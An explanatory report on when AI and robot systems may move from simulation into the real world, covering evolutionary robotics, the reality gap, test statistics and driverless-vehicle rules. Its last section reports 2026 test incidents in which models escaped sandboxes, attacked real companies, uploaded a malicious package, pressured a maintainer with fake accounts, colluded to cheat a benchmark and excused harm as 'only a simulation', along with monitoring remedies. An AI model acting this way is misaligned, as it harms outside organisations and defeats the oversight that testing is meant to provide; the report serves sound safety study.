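# Which AI activities should stay in simulation and which may enter the real world, and how the line could be regulated

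## What counts as simulation, and which AI systems raise the question?

Engineers usually develop robots and AI agents (programs that take actions rather than only answer questions) in computer simulations before letting them act on real land, people or computer networks. A simulated robot can fall over repeatedly without hurting anyone, but a real one can injure a bystander or wreck a crop, so somebody has to judge when the machine is ready for the real world. That judgement is fairly ordinary engineering if the machine stays as it was built. It is harder if the machine keeps changing after release, and harder still if machines reproduce with slight variations, as organisms do. Regulators have faced similar problems with genetically engineered organisms and driverless farm machinery.

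### From the simulator to the farm

One hypothetical example is a small wheeled robot that spots weeds with a camera and pulls them up with an arm. Its control software first runs in a physics simulator, a program that computes the soil, the light, the rows of lettuce and the grip of the wheels. The software receives simulated camera images and sends commands to simulated motors. If the robot uproots the lettuce, the team restarts the run. A simulation is a computed environment in which a system's actions have no direct effect on people, property or nature outside it.

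The team then builds the machine and tests it in a laboratory arena, a walled floor with trays of real seedlings. The software runs in an isolated test environment, a set of computers cut off from outside networks so that it cannot reach real systems elsewhere. The walls keep the machine itself inside the arena, which makes this also a very small confined trial, meaning a test in the real world with barriers that limit what the system can reach.

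People often confuse simulation with isolation, partly because they call both of them "sandboxes". (A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme for trying out a product under supervision.) A simulator on an office computer with an internet connection is not isolated, while the arena with its disconnected computers is isolated but not simulated. The difference matters a good deal for an agent that writes and runs code, but hardly at all for a weeding arm.

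The next stage after the arena is a fenced outdoor plot. The trial is still confined, but the robot now encounters rain, stones, uneven light and wildlife. It can ruin the plot, but the fence keeps it off the neighbour's field. A working farm has no such fence, and the robot shares the ground with farmhands, livestock and perhaps a public footpath. This is open use, meaning operation in the real world without barriers built for the trial. For organisms, the legal term is "deliberate release", while AI and machinery laws have their own definitions of real-world testing.

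With each move, the team learns more about how the robot really behaves but loses some of its ability to undo a mistake. The robot's real behaviour can differ from its behaviour in simulation, a difference roboticists call the reality gap.

### Fixed, learning and evolving systems

How much that loss matters depends on what sort of system is moving. Makers settle the behaviour of many robots beforehand. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018), a review of robot groups that adapt together, describes a large body of work that aims to design or optimise a robot's control rules before deployment. The makers may well have used machine learning to produce these rules, but the controller is fixed once that learning has stopped. A fixed controller can still respond to its surroundings. For example, a weeding robot that practised on both wet and dry simulated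 soil may slow down in mud without learning anything new.

Other systems keep learning in use. If the weeding robot updates how it identifies weeds after every day's work, by September it is no longer quite the system that passed its tests in April. Bredeche and colleagues argue for accepting this because sometimes nobody can model the environment well enough in advance, and a controller that keeps developing after deployment does not depend on the simulator having been accurate. The survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) cites the RECAP method, which uses demonstrations, a robot's own attempts and expert corrections to improve a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The survey also points out that every physical attempt changes the environment and nobody can count on an automatic reset, a difficulty that simulation lacks.

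The timing of the updates seems to matter more here than the source of the data. A company might collect a season's data from its robots, retrain the controller in the office, test the new version and send it out. Each version is then a fixed system. If the robots instead update themselves between rows of lettuce, they weed with a version that nobody has tested.

An evolving system is a population rather than a single machine. Its members give rise to copies with heritable variation, and some variants spread more than others. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from biology to explain how this works for robots. The genotype is the robot's specification, equivalent to DNA, and the phenotype is the physical robot built from it. For the weeding robot, the genotype might be a file that lists the number of wheels, the length of the arm, the position of the camera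 and the layout of the controller.

Reproduction then takes two steps. First, a program writes a new genotype, either by making random changes to one parent's file (mutation) or by mixing the files of two parents (recombination). Engineers have done this entirely digital step for decades. Second, something has to build the robot that the new file describes, which Eiben and colleagues identify as the crucial technical difficulty. Selection then gives robots that work well a higher chance of becoming parents.

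Evolution does not always need new bodies, though. In the systems that Bredeche and colleagues review, the genotype describes only the controller. Each robot tracks its own performance, transmits its genome to other robots (for instance, any within radio range), stores the genomes it receives, and from time to time replaces its controller with a varied offspring of the stored ones. No central authority picks the parents. A fleet of identical weeding robots could evolve this way without anyone making a new part. Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Things*, call such systems weakly embodied, and reserve "strongly embodied" for those in which physical objects themselves come into being and disappear.

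It also matters who does the selecting. In a breeder setting, people choose which variants to copy, while in an ecosystem setting, variants spread by their own success. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a 2021 appraisal of the field, gives an example near each end of this range. Engineers who want robots to monitor a rain forest could build a mock-up of it in a garden, supervise evolution there, stop when they find a good design and manufacture copies. A robot population sent to make another planet habitable might instead keep evolving indefinitely, without direct human oversight. The rain forest robots would no longer be evolving once they were deployed, and they would be fixed systems unless they also learned after deployment.

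The categories can overlap within one machine. Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (2017), in *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, sort a robot's features into fixed, learnable and evolvable ones. For example, the designers may fix a neural network as the controller, let evolution vary its structure and let learning set the strengths of its connections. Robots whose bodies evolve more or less have to learn too, because random variation can give a new robot a body that its inherited controller cannot operate.

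### Evolved robots since 2000

Robot evolution has mostly been done in simulation, especially the evolution of bodies. Researchers were already testing evolving controllers on physical robots in the 1990s, but always in bodies that people had designed.

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) built physical robots from designs evolved in simulation, a step that later work keeps returning to. Their system, GOLEM, started with 200 empty designs that had no bars, motors or artificial neurons. Mutations added, removed and altered parts, and a simulator scored each design by how far it moved over a fixed period. After 300 to 600 generations, the researchers picked some of the highest-scoring designs, printed their bodies in plastic and snapped in the motors by hand. They had built three robots at the time of publication. One travelled 38.4 centimetres,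 compared with 38.5 in simulation (after a correction for its smaller printed size). Another travelled 23.4 centimetres, compared with 85.1 in simulation, because its limbs slipped on a real floor in a way the simulated friction had not captured.

So GOLEM's evolution stayed in simulation, and only its products entered the real world. For years few projects went further. Eiben and colleagues list a machine from 2005 that could build a replica of itself, but the replica was an exact clone, so selection had no variation to work on. A project on swimming robot fish did build successive generations in hardware to study how backbones evolved, but each generation took weeks of manual work, and the team could run only a few. In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield reckoned that one could count the physical robots with evolved bodies on one hand.

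The Robot Baby project of 2016 moved reproduction into hardware. Jelisavcic and colleagues built a habitat of 2.2 by 3.0 metres with wooden walls to stop the robots from escaping, so the project is a real example of a confined trial. Two robots, the "spider" and the "gecko", first had to learn to walk towards a red light, and each counted as an adult once it got close enough. The two adults then exchanged messages over a wireless network and sent their genomes to a server, which mixed and mutated them. The team printed and assembled the offspring by hand. A new robot took about a day to make.

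This was one reproductive cycle with one child. With only two robots there was no choice of mate, and the researchers were clear that they had not created an evolving population. They estimated that such a population would require about 100 robots in a month, with no more than 40 in existence at once, in an arena of some 80 square metres. They considered that feasible, with limits that were "mainly practical".

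The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a British and Dutch collaboration, tried to automate the construction of evolved robots. In *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) presented a demonstrator for a system that 3D-prints a body and then attaches ready-made motors and sensors where the genotype specifies. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) described the results in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*. Body plans evolved in simulation, and a robot arm assembled the printed robots, but many of the designs that the simulation allowed were impossible to build or would have malfunctioned. The printer worked upwards from a flat plate, so every robot had a flat underside, where variation would help a ground robot most. The power supply could support at most four walking limbs. The population drifted towards flat, ring-shaped bodies. Angus and colleagues present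 the work as lessons learned rather than as a successful system for others to copy.

Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University built "legged metamachines" out of half-metre modules, each with its own motor, battery and computer. In the university's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), Kriegman calls them "the first robots to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer". They ran over gravel, mud, grass and tree roots without retraining.

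The university's announcement describes the "evolving" as breeding and mutation, but the preprint by Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, describes a search that is less like breeding. A neural network compressed the range of possible bodies into a genotype of eight numbers, and a statistical method (Bayesian optimisation) used the results so far to pick which designs to simulate next. The team assembled three designs from the search and a fourth that people had designed. The fourth kept moving after it lost modules because the researchers had already trained a controller on a range of damage scenarios. On the distinction drawn above, the metamachines are therefore fixed systems, although the announcement presents them as adapting to the world. Yu and colleagues state that the machines cannot yet rebuild or copy themselves,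 but note that variation among designs would allow further selection in the field.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Columbia University, describes machines that grow by taking in parts of other machines. This growth might one day supply the material for reproduction, but it involves no inherited specification, so it is not evolution by itself.

*Real-World Robot Evolution* concluded in 2021 that nobody had yet built a full system of robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world. That still appears to be true in late 2026. *Physical AI* notes that a prominent study of evolved bodies took place only in simulation, so it does not show that deployed robots can redesign their own hardware. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a September 2026 paper on AI programs that improve their own code, treats hardware evolution as a longer-term target and would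 require any changed body to pass simulation, software and physical safety tests first.

Evolving robot bodies have stayed in simulation so far mainly because they are hard to build. Printers are slow, batteries are weak and somebody usually has to tighten the screws. Software is much less constrained, since one robot can send a controller to another by radio. Even for bodies, it would be unwise to rely on manufacturing difficulty as a permanent safeguard, because a robot arm could already do much of the assembly in 2023. Two questions therefore need deliberate answers: which activities may move from simulation into confined trials and open use, and who decides?

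## What can a simulation show about behaviour in the real world?

The decision to let a machine out of simulation depends partly on how well it performed there. Speed is one good reason to do most of the testing in software. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment that evolved obstacle avoidance on a real robot less than six centimetres across, where 100 generations took 65 hours. Jakobi's own simulation ran the equivalent of 17 months of trials in about four hours on a 1990s workstation. Simulation is also safer if it has no route to real systems, which is not always true for AI agents. Simulated evidence is therefore plentiful, but it is hard to know how much of it carries over to the real world.

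### Where the reality gap comes from

Simulators handle rigid objects moving through empty space quite well, but problems mostly arise when objects touch. Whether a gripper holds a seedling depends on friction, how far the stem bends and exactly where the fingers land, all of which a simulator has to approximate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list inaccurate contact physics and friction among the main sources of the gap between simulation and reality, along with mismatches in lighting and surface texture. Real sensors are also noisy, and real trials do not repeat exactly. Badithela and colleagues point out that a robot that starts twice from the same position may succeed once and fail once, because nobody can fully control the light or the placement of objects.

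People are even harder to simulate. A simulated farmhand follows the paths that a programmer or statistical model supplies, so a simulation may miss a worker stepping over the robot to fetch a dropped hat. Many simulations leave people out. Lehman (2019) observes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that the simulated worlds of evolutionary robotics usually contain little beyond the task itself, such as walls, a light switch or some tokens to collect. A robot cannot damage anything important in such a world, so the absence of damage there is not evidence that it would avoid damage elsewhere.

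Optimisers, meaning procedures that try many designs and keep the best scorers, make these errors matter more because they tend to select designs that benefit from them. If a simulated floor grips slightly too well when a robot leans to the left, variants that lean left will score higher and leave more copies, even though nobody intended this and the program has no way to identify the error. The winning design is therefore more likely than a typical one to owe part of its score to a flaw in the simulator, and this problem grows as the search becomes more intensive.

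Simulator errors are different from badly chosen goals, though the results can look similar. Lehman recounts how Karl Sims, an early researcher on virtual creatures, rewarded simulated bodies for moving forward and got tall, rigid ones that fell over in the right direction. The fault was in the scoring, and better physics would not have helped, because a real tower would fall over too.

Jakobi describes robot behaviour that worked only in simulation. In experiments published in 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in a simulator with more random noise than the real robot experienced. Some controllers came to use the noise, so they scored reliably in simulation but "failed miserably" on the real robot. The noise was random from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to depend on it.

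### Simulating less, and varying it more

In response to this failure, Jakobi proposed fairly crude simulators that stop controllers from relying on the inaccurate parts. Until then, engineers had generally tried to make simulators as accurate as possible.

The designer begins by listing the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, and models only those. Everything else in the program is filler, which must have some value for the program to run but has no basis in reality. The designer changes the filler at random from one trial to the next, so widely that any controller relying on it will do badly in some trials. The designer also varies the modelled interactions, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong. Evolution then favours controllers that ignore the filler and tolerate small errors in the rest. The changes have to come between trials because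 the 1995 controllers learned to exploit noise that stayed the same from trial to trial.

Jakobi tested this on a memory task. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and at a T-junction has to turn towards the side where the lamp was. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing one of the walls. The real maze has an opening behind the robot at this point, but the simulation had a wall there, and the sensor readings from that stretch of wall were set high, low or random depending on the trial. Jakobi also varied the width of the corridors, the response of the sensors and the drift in the wheels. On the real robot, an evolved controller took the correct turn in all 60 trials.

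A harder test used a larger robot with a camera, which had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the real hardware, which were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi evolved a controller in simulation that succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials with the lamps on. The controllers evolved on hardware had experienced only one sort of lighting, while the simulated ones had to cope with many, so real-world training does not automatically produce more robust controllers.

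With this method, no working controller evolves if the simulation varies too much, and the type of neural network used in the earlier hardware experiments failed in Jakobi's simulation run after run. The designer must also know in advance which interactions the behaviour depends on. There are many more of these for a weeding robot that shares a field with dogs and seasonal workers than for a robot in a maze.

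Roboticists now use a broader version of the idea, called domain randomisation. Before each simulated run, the program draws random values for uncertain parameters, such as the friction of the soil, the weight of the arm, the delay in the motors and the angle of the sun, each from a set range. The controller has to work across all these ranges, in the hope that the real values fall within them. This protects against wrong values for the parameters that the designers thought to vary, but not against processes missing from the simulation, such as mud building up on the wheels over an afternoon.

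A third remedy is to correct the simulator with real data. The team drives the real robot over real soil, records how much the wheels slip, and adjusts the simulated friction until the simulated robot slips by the same amount. It then compares the two robots on runs not used for the adjustment, and repeats the process where they still disagree. Badithela and colleagues describe an earlier system, SIMPLER, which combined such measurements with edited camera images and produced simulated rankings of robot controllers that matched the real ones. The correction is only as good as the data, so measurements from a dry April are of little use for predicting how the robot will behave in a wet October.

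### Robots inside video models

Learned world models take this fitting to real data much further. A learned world model is a video generator trained on recordings of robots at work. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that the cameras would show afterwards. The robot's controller (roboticists usually say "policy") uses the generated images to pick its next movement, and the cycle repeats. Whatever the model captures about friction comes from the recordings, since nobody enters a value for it.

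*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) checked such a simulator against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The researchers compared eight versions of a controller on five tabletop tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode started from real camera images and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

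The team then edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, soft toys as distractions, or unfamiliar objects to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the strongest controller, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. Image editing also let the researchers set up scenes that would be reckless to try with a real person. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand next to the block. Told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. Both behaviours also occurred in real trials with props. Simulated accidents like these are useful because they give the team something specific to check on the real robot, but they cannot show how many real dangers the simulator missed. The simulator was also still unreliable at modelling contact, especially with small objects.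 In one clip, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, compared a world model with RoboArena, a public leaderboard of trials on real robots. They ran eight controllers through 4,186 simulated episodes of 30 seconds each, using 100 hours of processor time, and a second AI model scored the videos. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six controllers and 540 evaluations.

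Jeon and colleagues also edited the scenes to look like mines, operating rooms, a nuclear facility and other places where large-scale robot testing is impractical. The results still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, and they suggest that the method could support safe evaluation before robots go to such places. But no robot worked in a real mine or nuclear facility for the study, so the result mostly shows that the controllers kept their order when the scenery changed.

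A high correlation also leaves room for large errors. A simulator that added ten percentage points to every controller's success rate would have a correlation of 1. Measured biases go in both directions. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator was too pessimistic, while the one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores slightly higher than the real ones, and both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces some of this optimism to generated videos in which failed grasps turn into successful ones. Its method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional physics simulator rather than real robots. A constant bias hardly matters to an engineer choosing between two prototypes, but an optimistic bias is a serious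 problem for an official deciding whether either of them may work near people.

Even the rankings may not hold for new controllers. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Evolution inside a world model would tend to produce such controllers.

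### How much a clean record proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Jakobi's 60 successes in the maze are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

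The rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that the system stays the same throughout. If a robot updates its own controller every evening, then strictly speaking its earlier trials no longer count, unless somebody can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

For simulated trials there is an additional term. Let d be the total variation distance between simulated and real outcomes, which is the largest gap, over all possible events, between an event's probability in simulation and its probability in reality. Failure is one such event, so

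real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d.

A million simulated runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate at no more than 3 in a million. If the real rate can exceed the simulated rate by up to d, and d is 1 in 1,000, the real rate is at most 0.001003, or about 1 in 1,000. A billion runs without a failure would only lower that bound to 0.001000003. The real rate may well be much lower than the bound, but simulated runs cannot show that it is. More accurate physics in the simulator might reduce d, but only real trials could establish that it had.

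A d of 1 in 1,000 is also a generous assumption. If trials are scored only as success or failure, d is the difference between the simulated and real rates, and the average error in *DreamTrue* corresponds to a d of about 0.07. A team could try to show that d is smaller by running matched pairs of trials, one simulated and one real, from the same starting conditions. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 3,000 pairs without a disagreement to show that d is no more than 1 in 1,000. But 3,000 real trials without a failure would establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 without any simulation.

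Simulation can still reduce the amount of real testing needed for less demanding claims. Badithela and colleagues average the scores from a large number of simulated trials, then correct that average by adding the average difference between real and simulated scores on a small set of matched trials. The correction removes the error entirely if the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere. If the differences vary widely, the result is still valid but its uncertainty stays large.

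The researchers tested this method with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. For a controller trained on a single task, real and simulated scores in the matched set had a correlation of 0.72. Real tests on 60 objects alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding 700 simulated evaluations narrowed it to 0.16. Reaching that precision this way took over 25% fewer real tests than real testing alone would have. For a more general controller, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. The researchers ran up to 50,000 simulated evaluations of this second controller, but precision stopped improving after about 5,000 because there were only 60 matched comparisons. When they restricted the same controller to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to roughly zero and simulation no longer reduced the number of real tests needed.

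A saving of a quarter is useful, but it is far too small to close the gap between 60 trials and the millions needed for rare accidents. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the scale of that problem for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Even a very safe fleet will probably have a fatal crash at some point, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The answer was 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

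They concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release through test driving alone, and would need other methods as well, including simulation. Real trials take too long to establish an upper limit on the rate of very rare failures. Simulated trials are fast enough, but only real trials can measure the error in their results. Less severe events are much easier to measure because they happen often enough to count. Measuring how often a weeding robot uproots lettuces takes days, while measuring how often it causes serious injuries might take longer than the product's lifetime.

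### What vehicle regulators ask for

Vehicle regulators have responded by asking for several kinds of evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, for countries with different systems of vehicle certification. They cover road vehicles, while farm robots come under separate and sometimes staged permits.

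The rules use what UNECE calls a multi-pillar method. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists the method's parts as simulation, track testing and real-world testing. Simulation can run through thousands of dangerous situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a van at every plausible speed. On a track, engineers can repeat some of those situations with real tyres, brakes and sensors, and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. Tests on public roads then expose the vehicle to weather and human behaviour that nobody planned.

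The manufacturer must combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after release. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring is particularly important given Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, because only vehicles in use will cover enough miles to reveal the rarest failures. Relying on monitoring also means that some of the safety evidence arrives after the public has taken on the risk.

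UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". UNECE's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving named five properties to examine: what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill its users need, and whether it suits the particular vehicle and conditions. An assessor therefore judges a simulator for a stated purpose, because a tool that predicts braking on dry asphalt very well may be useless for snow. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would have manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

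Someone also has to decide what to include in the simulated scenes. In May 2026 the UN experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

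The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. UN working groups are considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, with the driverless rules as one model. Among the unresolved issues, GlobalAutoRegs lists the levels of credibility and the size of safety margins, which would be an official allowance for d.

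## When does a simulated environment fail to keep an AI system inside?

Developers use simulation to collect evidence about how a system behaves and to prevent it from doing harm in the meantime. People easily confuse these two uses because a physics simulator usually serves both. The simulated weeding robot sends its commands to simulated motors, so it cannot damage real lettuce however badly it steers. But this protection depends entirely on where the commands go. If an engineer left the software also connected to the real arm, the simulation would produce the same evidence, but the arm would swing around the workshop.

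To test AI agents that work on computer networks, testers build simulated companies from real computers running real software, with invented staff and documents. A command that breaks into a simulated company would work equally well on a real one with the same weakness. Only the network boundary keeps the agent away from real companies, so a realistic simulation with an internet connection produces evidence about the agent but does not prevent it from causing harm. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had acted on real outside systems during tests.

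### Tests that reached the internet

Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers run them without some of the safeguards in their released products, because they want to measure what the underlying model can do.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and had earlier used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge.

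Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and in September it published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

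In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Neither company knew this at the time.

In one test, the simulated target had nearly the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, then searched for it and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to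 give up, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it then entered a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

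Meta and Google also reported incidents in tests that Irregular ran. In August, Meta attributed its case to a "misconfiguration" that had given a model internet access (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta promised a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). The public learned of the intrusions about four months after they happened, when The Wall Street Journal first reported them (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026).

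The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched on internet access to give models the tools that a real attacker would have. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute concluded that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

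### Does it matter what the model was told?

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it considered its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because they had been told that they had no internet access. In September it also identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. The company also conceded that it should not have relied solely on what Claude wrote to determine what Claude believed.

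If false information caused the behaviour, accurate information should prevent it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence, and the models responded differently.

The internal research model seemed to act with less restraint when the evidence suggested a simulation. In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the internet was simulated. It always stopped when they instead inserted a statement that the target was real.

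Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the site belonged to an established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation looks more like an excuse for its actions than their cause. When stronger evidence that the system was real was added to replays just before the model committed to the upload, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still took actions outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original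 route. Anthropic also showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK test in simulation and found a similar mismatch. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies.

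Simulated reconstructions are imperfect evidence because a model may suspect that the situation is fake. In Anthropic's version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The program running the scenarios was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict what the models would do elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, because a model may give the same justification when the situation is real.

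Training in simulation may encourage a model to treat simulated actions as harmless. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and called it acceptable because the website or application was fake. It once decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox.

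Realism makes the model's own judgement an even weaker barrier. Testers add convincing company names and busy networks because a crude imitation would produce poor evidence. A model that strays onto the real internet therefore sees roughly what it would see in a good simulation. Mythos 5 took real security scanners for scripted actors when they installed its package. Its reasoning was biased, but even a careful model could make that mistake if the simulation were realistic enough.

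### Were these just configuration errors?

Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available, and blamed "human oversight" for the invented company name that matched a real company's web domain, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. It argued that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. Anthropic likewise believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In all four, Claude kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. In the three that Anthropic reported first, Claude also did not copy itself out of the test environment.

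Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should first let the model try to escape, offline and under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models given an impossible task tend to look for one outside the environment. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope. Anthropic has also built its own monitor, which blocks escape attempts before they take effect and alerts a person.

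Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Such instructions help, but their effect fades. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it was reminded of its permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The engineering explanation fits the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases well, but not the other two. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be sealed, and its models got out through a flaw that nobody could have put on a checklist. The UK institute had opened its connection on purpose. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do. The company also accepts that existing safeguards may not be enough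 for stronger models. A source familiar with the Meta case told CNN (2026) that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes.

Known remedies also depend on someone noticing the error. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its July report.

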